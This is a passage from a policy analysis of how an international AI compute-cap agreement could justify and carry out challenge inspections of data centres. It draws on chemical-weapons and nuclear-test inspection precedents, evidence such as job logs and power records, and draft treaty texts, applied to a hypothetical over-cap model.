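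Intelligence about the site deserves more protection, because disclosing it could expose a person. State A can explain how Model M came about without it.

### Who has to prove what after a weak answer

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires an accused state to supply information "sufficient to answer the doubt". During a challenge inspection, the state also has the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. The state therefore has a duty to explain itself, but a poor explanation doesn't mean it has broken the treaty, and the accuser should still have to prove the breach.

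Governments sometimes treat the fact that something happened in a state's territory as evidence that the state was responsible. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, Korczynski (2026) argued on Germany's behalf that Russia had the "means, motive and opportunity" to poison Navalny because he died in a Russian prison. The inference is fairly strong for a prisoner, because the state controls who reaches him and what he eats. It would be much weaker for a private company's computers, which the accused state's officials may never have seen.

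A refusal to answer can count against the accused. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat non-cooperation as a sign of a substantive violation, as nuclear inspectors have done, or define it as a procedural violation. Its strength as evidence depends on how often innocent developers would also fail to answer. Suppose that 90 percent of violators and 30 percent of innocent developers would produce no convincing records, the innocent ones because they had discarded them or feared exposing their secrets. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so a failure to produce convincing records raises the probability of a violation from 14 percent after a forensic flag to 33 percent.

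Suppose the agreement requires developers to keep such records and gives them a confidential way to show them, so that only 5 percent of innocent developers fail to do so. The ratio rises to 18 and the probability to 74 percent. These rates are invented, but a failure to show records is stronger evidence when innocent developers can easily show them. Drafters who want such a failure to count as evidence should therefore first make it easy for honest developers to comply. In the earlier example, inspection was worthwhile above 20 percent, so either probability would justify an inspection, but not a finding that State A had knowingly hidden a run.

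A rule about silence would not have applied to Russia, which answered in two days in 2021 and in eight days in 2026. The agreement should therefore list what an answer about a training run must contain, such as the total compute by stage, the dates, the sites and the hashes of the checkpoints. The treaty body's staff could then judge whether an answer was complete before anyone argued about whether it was true. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state makes that judgement, although it is not neutral.

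### Whether a reply period gives time to remove evidence

North Korea was burying one suspected waste site while the IAEA was still asking questions about the country's plutonium. A developer can delete its job logs in minutes, while an accuser using paragraph 4 of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention could wait 12 days for a first answer, including the time the Council may take to forward messages.

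A 10-day reply period allows hardly more deletion than a one-day period, because a developer can start deleting evidence as soon as it is warned. Extra time helps a developer that wants to forge records or rehearse its staff. But an honest developer also needs time to find the real records, and a very short deadline would lead many innocent companies to give bad answers.

If the developer had deposited hashes of its checkpoints during training, it could still delete the checkpoints, but the treaty body would know that they had existed, and a forged replacement wouldn't match the hashes. For records without hashes, State A could have 24 hours to order the developer and its cloud provider to preserve everything and deposit hashes of whatever they held. State A would then have the remaining nine days to explain.

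An accuser with good evidence about a particular building may not want to give even that much notice. The agreement should let it request entry immediately, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Model M's accuser probably has no such evidence, so it has to ask for the developer's records first and accept the risk of giving notice.

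## What inspectors could establish on site

At a data centre, inspectors need to find evidence that would be different if the developer had trained Model M elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed procedure for challenge inspections, but inspectors have followed it only in exercises.

### From the point of entry to the gate

The Director-General chooses the team from a list of approved inspectors and leaves out nationals of the accusing and accused states. The accused state learns which site they want at least 12 hours before they arrive at the point of entry, usually an airport. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex then sets these deadlines, counted from the team's arrival:

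- Within 12 hours, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- Within 24 hours, it must accept the accuser's perimeter or propose another, which has to enclose the whole of the first.
- Within 36 hours, it must bring the team to the perimeter.
- Within 108 hours, it must let the team in.

If the two sides have not agreed on the perimeter after 72 hours at the site, the state's proposed perimeter becomes final. A state that uses all the time available therefore has at least 120 hours (five days) between learning the location and letting inspectors in. Most declared sites have a faster procedure, with a limit of 24 hours to reach the perimeter and three hours for the briefing, which cuts the minimum to 39 hours. Drafters of an AI agreement could apply the faster procedure to every registered data centre.

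While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits. They can photograph traffic and inspect departing vehicles, within negotiated limits, but they can't search people or private cars. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop where 28 experts went through the procedure step by step. They heard about a trial inspection at a chemical plant where dozens of vehicles left at once during a shift change. The inspectors gave up on checking them all and concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums.

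That was sensible at a chemical plant, but it would achieve little at a data centre. A drive containing years of job logs fits in a pocket, and an employee can delete the originals without leaving the building. Securing a data centre would require preventing deletion, so as soon as the state learns the location, the operator should have to suspend deletion and copy its logs to storage that nobody can alter.

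### What the host may cover up

The inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors can see inside the perimeter. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitutional obligations on property and searches, but may protect national security. It can remove papers, cover equipment, admit only one inspector or limit access to a random selection of rooms. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

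Part X also lets the host cover computers and log them off. Computers are usually incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, but they are the main thing inspectors would examine at a data centre. An AI agreement that copied this clause would therefore let State A withhold most of the evidence. The drafters would need to list records that the host must always produce, such as the dates and sizes of large jobs, while allowing the host to hide the underlying code and data.

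According to Tucker, the OPCW's staff thought that a chemical inspection team could realistically collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site. The OPCW also required software that hides part of each result to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, the software shows only whether a banned chemical is present, and the chemist can't tell whether the match is partial or even whether the machine is working.

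The same problem would apply to a sealed computer that compared a data centre's files with Model M and answered yes or no. Before trusting its answer, inspectors should test the computer on one file they know matches and one they know doesn't.

The accuser may send an observer, whom the host should normally accept. The observer can stay in touch with the accuser's embassy and make recommendations, and the team must keep them informed. However, they may enter only the areas that the host allows. At a data centre, the observer would probably be an AI specialist from a rival country, and State A would want to keep them well away from the screens.

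The inspection lasts at most 84 consecutive hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning and a draft final report within 20 days of the inspection. The final report describes the facts and how much access the host gave, and the Executive Council then reaches the verdict.

The 84-hour limit would be tight at a large data centre. With eight chips to a server, 117,000 H100s fill about 14,600 servers. Reading every serial number in that time would mean checking 174 servers an hour without a break, so inspectors would have to take a sample.

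### British and Dutch rehearsals

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. Everything known about how the procedure works therefore comes from rehearsals.

Britain held six practice challenge inspections at government sites over about two years while the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1990), it wanted to learn whether it could demonstrate compliance and still protect its secrets. Cooper (1990) explains in *Inspections on Request* that inspectors in the early exercises had to argue their way into buildings and sometimes then found them empty. This made them more suspicious and more demanding.

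The British responded by letting inspectors choose a random sample. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, inspectors could enter any 20 percent of the bunkers. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again offered access to up to 20 percent. Cooper thought this free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. That seems too strong, because if one zone in 40 held something illegal, inspectors who chose eight at random would miss it 80 percent of the time. The method is better suited to detecting large violations. If a training run had used half of 40 identical halls, inspectors who chose eight at random would miss every hall involved only about 0.2 percent of the time.

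A data hall that took part in a training run looks the same afterwards as one that didn't. Access to randomly selected parts of a site would help inspectors estimate how many chips it has, but wouldn't show what the chips had been used for.

The OPCW held a larger rehearsal at a chemical plant in Delft in September 2007. The invented accusation was that the plant had made and sold BZ, an incapacitating agent, and had cleaned up a spill. According to the OPCW's *Report on Challenge Inspection Exercise* (2007), 26 staff with two tons of equipment inspected 34 buildings and areas in about three days. They analysed four samples, one of which combined wipes from 10 of the 27 reactors in the suspect building. If the plant had made BZ in only one reactor and the inspectors had chosen at random, that sample had a 37 percent chance of including a wipe from that reactor.

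They also asked for records of reactor use, maintenance, waste, stocks, security and medical treatment. A special group investigated the spill by questioning staff and comparing accident reports with records of who had entered the plant and who had needed treatment. This kind of cross-checking is probably the best model for a data centre inspection.

In the exercise, the team found no facts to support the accusation. The OPCW judged that its staff could carry out every task of a challenge inspection, though they needed more practice at watching exits, which they had done only during office hours. Its report mentions no planted evidence, so the exercise is a poor guide to how often inspectors would catch a real violator.

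Other exercises exposed gaps in expertise. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. Tucker's workshop also noted that the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) reports that the organization had added forensic and criminal investigation experience to its inspectors' job descriptions, but the forensic course it describes covered subjects such as chemical profiling and biometrics. An AI inspection agency would need computer specialists on its approved list before the first request, since there would be no time to vet them afterwards.

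### The search for a nuclear test in Jordan

The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty (CTBTO) has rehearsed a longer search. Its *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)* describes how inspectors looked for signs of a fictional nuclear explosion in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014. They had about ten times as long as a chemical weapons team would get.

In a CTBT on-site inspection exercise, forty inspectors used 15 of the treaty's 17 permitted techniques. They started with satellite images and flights over the area, then moved on to more intrusive techniques such as mapping magnetic fields. Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* reports that the inspectors narrowed the search to one small area and found traces of the relevant radioactive substances there. The head of the evaluation team preliminarily judged that the exercise succeeded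 "on its own terms", according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*.

The inspectors had practised listening for small aftershocks in Austria and Hungary. According to CTBTO (2015), the mountainous terrain near the Dead Sea limited the method in ways they had not expected from those rehearsals. Data centre inspectors should expect similar surprises, especially since nobody appears to have published a rehearsal of searching a data centre for an old training run.

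The Jordan team could also afford to search step by step because radioactive traces would still be there the following week.

### Evidence inside a data centre

At a data centre, inspectors could look for at least six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would expose | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count and serial numbers | Whether the site had enough computing power | The owner's total capacity and suppliers | Usually years, until the owner replaces the chips |
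| Network layout | Whether the chips could all work on one run | The design of the cluster | Until someone rewires the halls |
| Power records | When the site was running hard | Working patterns, including any military use | Often years at the electricity company |
| Job logs | Which jobs ran, when and on how many chips | The size and timing of every project | Until the operator deletes them |
| Stored checkpoints and training data | Whether the site held unfinished versions of Model M | Weights, data and training methods | Until someone erases them |
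| Staff interviews | Dates, code names and the whereabouts of other records | Employees' identities and other projects | Years, though memories fade |

Inspectors could more easily use a site's hardware to rule it out than to show that Model M was trained there. On the earlier assumptions about speed, a site with 20,000 H100s would have needed 585 days to train the model. If it opened a year before the release, it could have done at most part of the training. Inspectors would still have to check delivery records and the building's electrical capacity in case the owner had moved chips out. Finding 150,000 well-connected H100s would show that a site could have trained Model M, but not that it did, since any similar site could have trained it too.

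Job logs would be the most useful evidence, if they still existed. The alleged run would have taken about 281 million H100-hours, and few jobs are near that size, so inspectors would soon find it even under a code name. If the developer had recorded it as thousands of smaller jobs, inspectors would have to add up the H100-hours of all the jobs that read or wrote the same series of checkpoints.

Finding Model M's finished weights on a disk would not prove that the model was trained there, because anyone can download them. Unfinished versions would be stronger evidence, particularly if they come with the optimizer's state, which developers seldom publish. Even these could be backups from another site, so inspectors would want logs that record which machines wrote the files.

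Interviews might reveal where to find those logs. Tucker reports that the OPCW's staff preferred not to give people the questions in advance, and employees may say more in an informal conversation than in a formal interview. Baker and colleagues count interviews among their six main ways to verify an AI agreement, but are unsure how useful they would be because accomplices may be good liars. It should be harder to lie about routine work. For example, a technician who claims that a hall stood idle in April would struggle to explain records showing that the chip maker replaced hundreds of failed chips from that hall that month.

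### Why a finished run is easier to hide than plutonium

The most common isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Inspectors in Syria were still finding uranium particles in 2025, about 18 years after a reactor there was bombed. A state can bury nuclear material or scrub a building, but it is likely to miss something.

The heat from a training run is gone within minutes, and the file it produces is already public in Model M's case. A chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off or the next job overwrites them. Chips may keep a few permanent records, such as counts of memory errors, but these don't show what the chip was calculating. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) notes the same difficulty with AI in weapons, where algorithms run "leaving no obvious visible markers".

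Inspectors who arrived after the run would depend mainly on records, which the operator can delete very quickly. If the operator encrypted its disks, destroying the key would make everything on them unreadable, even if the disks were still there for inspectors to count.

Deleting every copy is harder. The electricity company has its meter readings, the chip maker has its repair records, and a cloud provider has bills that its accountants and tax authorities may also hold. A developer that was deceiving its own government would struggle to delete all these records. If the government was helping the developer, it could order the other companies to delete their copies, although it would have less power over a foreign chip maker.

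### When a visit is worth demanding

An inspection is worth demanding only if a guilty site is likely to look different from an innocent one. Take the earlier case in which the evidence put the probability of a violation at 45 percent, and assume for simplicity that the accuser has named the right site. Inspectors will wrongly find incriminating evidence at 2 percent of innocent sites. The value of the visit then depends on how often they find real evidence at guilty ones:

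| Chance of finding evidence at a guilty site | Probability of a violation after finding nothing | Probability needed to justify the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the operator has deleted most records) | 43% | 71% |
| 60% (some records survive) | 25% | 29% |
| 95% (the operator had to keep protected logs) | 4% | 21% |

These rates are invented. The last column uses the earlier rule with K at 1 and B at 4, but assumes that the accuser gets the benefit only if the inspectors find the evidence. At 10 percent, for example, the benefit falls to 0.4 and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 0.4), or 71 percent.

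In the first row, the inspectors expose State A's secrets but barely help settle the dispute, because they neither catch a guilty developer nor clear an innocent one. Entry looked justified at 45 percent, but here it isn't, even though the evidence about Model M is the same.

A low chance of finding evidence also makes a state's cooperation less informative. The experts at Tucker's workshop expected a violator to refuse entry to a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing would do it less political harm than being caught. They thought an inspection would realistically find a "whiff of cordite" at most. A state that has erased its data centre has no need to refuse, since it can let the inspectors in and then claim that they cleared it.

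### Keeping the logs in advance

One option is to require logs before anyone makes an accusation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) sets out a detailed proposal for AI companies to limit the share of their computing power that goes into making models more capable, and to prove they have done so with regular audited disclosures, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's illustrations, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent.

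Each company would keep a database covering all its computing. An entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the dates, the code and the datasets, with links to any further jobs it started. An entry for customer work would list the account, the model and the number of tokens, and would include the text unless the customer's contract forbade the company to keep it. A third-party auditor would check the figures.

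Inspectors could use a database like this to look for Model M without searching every disk. A site with 150,000 H100s has 360 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the logs and idle time accounted for only 80 million, the unexplained 280 million would be about the size of the alleged run.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand determined cheating. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This is an estimate that nobody has yet tested by having a company try to deceive the auditors.

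If the 6 percent error applies to all the computing covered, how much it matters depends on the total. At the site with 150,000 chips, 6 percent of 100 days' work is 22 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well under the cap. For a company with a million H100s, the error over the same period would be 144 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to hide a run at twice the cap. Auditors of the largest companies would therefore need to check each site separately or reduce the error much further.

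Some ways of cheating would leave the totals intact. A company could record part of a training run as work for customers whose text it isn't allowed to keep, so the auditor would have no text to read. It could also train on computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen worry most about this method and about disguising capabilities research as other work. The disguise matters less under a compute cap, because a run counts towards the cap whatever the company calls it. They also warn that people inside a company could conspire without its leaders knowing.

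Independent equipment could make the logs harder to falsify. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. Simpler taps could work with existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get round both taps and on-chip logs until researchers have done much more work on both.

Logging would probably make challenge inspections of registered data centres much more conclusive, which would give a developer planning an undeclared run a stronger reason to use an unregistered site. Inspectors who found such a site might have no logs to read, but they could still establish that the owner had failed to register a large number of chips.

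## What draft AI agreements say about triggers for inspection

Inspectors would need grounds under the agreement to enter an unregistered data centre. Researchers have proposed several, but no government has adopted any of them.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would cause human extinction. Its website includes a draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt such development, published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It keeps much of the first draft's wording but changes who decides on inspections. Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP,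 a hundredth of the cap in Model M's case, and require states to report runs above 10^22 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility.

### What "credible information" means

Both drafts allow challenge inspections of suspected sites "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". They define these activities broadly, to include breaches of the limits on training, chips and research, but don't define "credible". The word ordinarily means that a source is worth believing, which is a fairly low standard. The drafts also use "credible information" to describe what a protected whistleblower provides, so one believable witness would presumably be enough to justify an inspection.

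The standard for using force is worryingly similar to the standard for inspection. The book's draft allows states to sabotage or destroy AI hardware when there is "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. It also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation has that aim. Force must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, but none of these conditions requires more certainty about the facts. A government could therefore argue that an estimate that justifies an inspection also justifies an attack. In the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ did not accept even matching serial numbers as sufficient grounds for a bombardment. Drafters should set a much higher standard for force than for inspection.

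Other proposals are no more precise. Wasil and colleagues would allow inspections at short notice on "suspicions of non-compliance". They leave the design of the institution that would judge those suspicions to later work. Daley would let a secretariat run jointly by the United States and China request managed access "when evidence suggests noncompliance". He wants the two governments to agree in advance what counts as a significant breach, which is useful, but they would still need to agree how much evidence of a breach would justify a request.

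Most research on verification has focused on whether inspectors could detect a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules on data centres within a few years with serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open. Scher and Thiergart come closer to a usable trigger. They suggest that data centres keep a registry of what their chips have done, then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. An agreement could allow a visit if too many chip-hours were unexplained.

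### Whether a finished model would count as evidence

None of these proposals names model forensics as grounds for an inspection. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect violations, from satellite images to chips that report their own use, and analysing a released model isn't among them. But "credible information" is an open category, unlike the test ban treaty's closed list of evidence, so a published analysis of Model M could qualify.

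*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that some people who break a research ban will leave public clues. It recommends that inspectors monitor published AI research, much as the IAEA reads scientific papers. A downloadable model would give inspectors more evidence than most public clues.

The low cap in the two drafts would make the estimate for Model M much more convincing as evidence of a violation. The estimate, 4 × 10^26 FLOP, is 400 times the cap of 10^24. Even with a one-sigma error factor of 10, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that the true figure exceeded the cap, on the same simple assumptions as before. The estimate is also 40,000 times the reporting threshold, so a state would find it hard to explain why it hadn't reported the run.

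A careful violator, however, would train a smaller model. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP is four times the drafts' cap, so analysts would face the same uncertainty as with Model M under the higher cap. The run would need only about 1,200 H100s for 100 days and would draw around 1.6 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A lower cap strengthens the case that a very large model broke it, but models only a few times over the cap can be trained at sites that are harder to find.

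State A could also reply that Model M was older than the agreement. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft agreement lets people keep using old models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, that allowance is 1/4,000 of the original compute, far too little for any published forensic method to measure. A lineage test might confirm that Model M descended from an old model, but outsiders could not tell whether the later training stayed within the allowance.

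The MIRI draft also restricts developers to training methods and model designs on an approved list when training above 10^22 FLOP. This rule may be easier to enforce from a downloaded file, because outsiders can usually read a model's design from its published files. If Model M had a new, unlisted design, they could show a probable breach without settling how many tokens the developer used. State A would then have to explain when the developer trained it.

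Daley argues that all evidence from a finished model comes late. In his view, a system that detects a banned run only after others have copied the model "provides information, not a warning", so he wants continuous checks during training as well as a rapid challenge process. Nobody can recall Model M once its weights are public, but an inspection might still stop the developer from training a more capable successor.

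### Naming a site and hearing the reply

The drafts refer to "suspected sites" but don't require coordinates in the request. Before it proposes an inspection, the council may seek more information from members and from countries outside the agreement. This would help with Model M, because the council could ask for the developer's records, or a foreign cloud provider's bills, without guessing which building to enter. By contrast, Baker describes challenge inspections as resolving suspicions about particular locations, which assumes that the accuser already suspects a specific site.

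State A would have 36 hours to acknowledge a formal question and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer. Scher and colleagues think five days may be too long because software spreads quickly. But five days is hardly enough for a technical defence. Repeating ten of Model M's thousand training intervals would take nine days on 3,000 H100s, so finishing in five days would require about 5,400 H100s. State A could send its logs in time, but nobody could check much of them before the deadline.

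Both drafts let an accuser request an inspection without first seeking clarification. Once the council approves, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials may search vehicles and people leaving the site, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may not search people. But the inspection article does not require anyone to preserve records, and 24 hours is ample time to delete job logs. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so State A could delay the inspection by rejecting names unless the two sides had already agreed on a list.

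### Who can stop an inspection

In the book's draft, a 15-member council approves inspections and an international agency carries them out. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and other governments are elected to the remaining ten. No member has a veto. Approval takes "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight votes. But the quorum is ten, so as few as six votes could be enough if the phrase means a majority of those present. The drafters should specify which they mean, since one or two votes could decide a disputed case. They should also bar the accuser and the accused from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

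Scher and colleagues give the decision to inspect to a council that acts by consensus and initially has only two members, the United States and China. If State A were either country, it could block every inspection on its own territory and also protect an ally. The challenge right would therefore work best against a country that neither member wanted to defend.

Their challenge inspections otherwise follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty 31 of the 41 council members must vote against an inspection to stop it. They call these inspections a "critical function" and argue that governments need a credible threat of detection. A veto for the two leading AI powers largely removes that threat for the countries where it matters most. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published six months later, keeps the unanimity rule.

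There are practical reasons for the veto. Neither the United States nor China is likely to sign an agreement that lets others send inspectors to its secret sites. The draft also puts American and Chinese inspectors in declared facilities, where they must approve each run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, so challenge inspections matter mainly for hidden sites. But a guilty state would use its veto to protect those sites. The accuser would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, and might turn to sanctions or force without anyone having inspected the site.

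Requiring a council vote is easier to defend when the council has many members. If State A refuses entry, other governments will have to pressure it, and they are more likely to do so if they voted for the inspection. These governments can also consider dangers that the agency's staff might overlook, such as exposing the weights of a military model. But a large trading partner could probably persuade eight of 15 members to withhold their support, a problem shared by the test ban treaty's approving vote.

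*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests international search warrants instead. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of properties, files and computers. The host would have no vote on individual searches. The judge could also give reasons for accepting or rejecting an estimate, which would help later accusers know what evidence to bring. But a country could withhold its consent until it got a judge who rarely approved searches, and any judge would need technical advisers whom both sides trusted.

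### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Inspections would be less politically difficult if no state had to accuse another. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 Uppsala University article, that governments don't request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose a global network that would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, and inspectors would also routinely visit the largest facilities.

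Syria under Assad fits their argument, since Russia protected it, but governments may also have stayed silent because they didn't know which building to name. An automatic trigger could help with both problems, because an anomaly in a power meter's readings identifies the building and no government has to make the accusation itself.

The article's list of data does not include analysis of released models. Drafters could add a rule that treats a model's release as an anomaly if its estimated compute exceeds the cap and no declared run matches it. Model M would then trigger the process without a formal accusation. Inspectors would still not know which site to visit, so the sensible automatic step would be to demand the developer's records.

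*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), the Uppsala study that scored arms control treaties, recommends giving priority to inspection triggers and depth of access. Its scoring system awards extra points for automatic triggers, so high scores for treaties that have them are not evidence that the triggers detected violations. The study's precedents are also rather different from inspections triggered by forensic model evidence. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, gives members quotas of observation flights that they can use without first interpreting an anomaly.

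False alarms are the main objection to automatic triggers. Suppose a network checks 100 data centres in State A every week, and each check of an innocent site has a one percent chance of a false alarm. The network would produce about one false alarm a week, or 52 a year. Both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so false alarms would use up the allowance by the middle of May. Requiring two alarms in a row from the same site would cut the number to about one every two years if the errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since the machinery that caused a false alarm one week would still be running the next.

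Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work. Calibration is partly a political choice, because governments would have to decide how large a run the system must detect, how reliably, and how many innocent developers it may disturb. It would also go out of date because, as they note, AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

A false alarm does less damage if inspectors learn little from the inspection it triggers. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate the compliance result from other information and let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

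The two drafts rely mostly on inspectors' discretion to protect secrets. Inspectors are to take "absolute care" with secrets and pass on only what is relevant. But the MIRI text also requires the agreement's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, unfiltered. If State A were China, anything sensitive in the inspectors' report would reach the United States.

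Neither draft penalises an accuser for an abusive request. The limit of 20 inspections protects the host from unlimited visits, but it doesn't limit how many requests one rival can make. A government friendly to the host could also use up the allowance early in the year by requesting harmless inspections, although the council would have to approve them.

The four fullest proposals compare as follows:

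| | Book's draft | US–China draft | Automatic triggers | Joint secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define enough evidence? | No | No | No, calibration is left open | No |
| Does it admit model forensics? | Probably, under "credible information" | Probably, on the same wording | Not among the listed data | Not mentioned, and too late for a warning |
| Must the request name a site? | Inspections are of "suspected sites" | Same | An anomaly may supply one | Not specified |
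| Can the accused reply first? | Within five days, but the step is optional | Same | Not specified | Not specified |
| What deters abuse? | Majority vote and 20 visits a year | Consensus and 20 visits a year | No accuser is needed, but false alarms remain | Separate channels would limit spying |

### Two illustrative rules applied to Model M

Drafters could fill these gaps with a lenient rule or a strict one. The following versions are illustrations and come from no existing proposal:

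| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the run | A published estimate above the cap, with no declared run that fits | At least a 95 percent chance of exceeding the cap, by a method tested on models of known compute, plus an independent second indicator |
| Evidence of the site | The developer owned or rented it at the relevant time | A record or witness placing the run there |
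| Reply | Five days, with an immediate order to preserve records | Ten days, after which staff must find the answer inadequate |
| Decision | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object | Goes ahead only if a majority approve |
| Deterrent to abuse | Each state has three requests a year | Suspension for hiding contrary evidence |

In both versions, neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Suppose the estimate for Model M has an error factor of 3, and the developer is known to have rented part of one large data centre during the likely training period. State A replies that the developer used unusually efficient methods but provides no logs.

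Under the lenient rule, the inspection would probably go ahead. The estimate is above the cap, no declared run fits, and the rental connects the developer to the site. State A's explanation might be true, but without logs it would be unlikely to persuade three quarters of the council to object.

Under the strict rule, the request would fail at the first condition. With an error factor of 3, the chance that Model M exceeded 10^26 FLOP is about 90 percent before adjusting for how rare violations are. Reaching 95 percent would take a central estimate of 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or an error factor no higher than about 2.3. Nobody has shown that an estimate from weights alone can be that accurate. The accuser would also need a second indicator and evidence that the developer used the rented machines for this run.

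The lenient rule would send inspectors to more innocent companies. For example, Vladimir Nesov's first compute estimate for Anthropic's Opus models could have met the lenient rule's test for a run, but would almost certainly have failed the strict rule's test. He later cut the estimate to below 10^26 FLOP.

At the invented rates used earlier, acting on every forensic flag would mean pursuing about ten innocent developers and 1.6 violators a year. If forensic flags and power records were independent evidence, requiring suspicious power records as well would reduce that to about two innocent developers and 1.3 violators, a large reduction in mistaken inspections for a fairly small loss in detection.

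Lowering the cap to 10^24 FLOP would let Model M pass the strict rule's numerical test, even with an error factor of 10. But the accuser would still need evidence that the run took place at a particular site, and the best evidence is usually in the developer's records. If inspectors can't see those records until they have met the strict rule, they may never be able to meet it. Drafters who want a strict rule for entering buildings would therefore need a more lenient one for demanding records.
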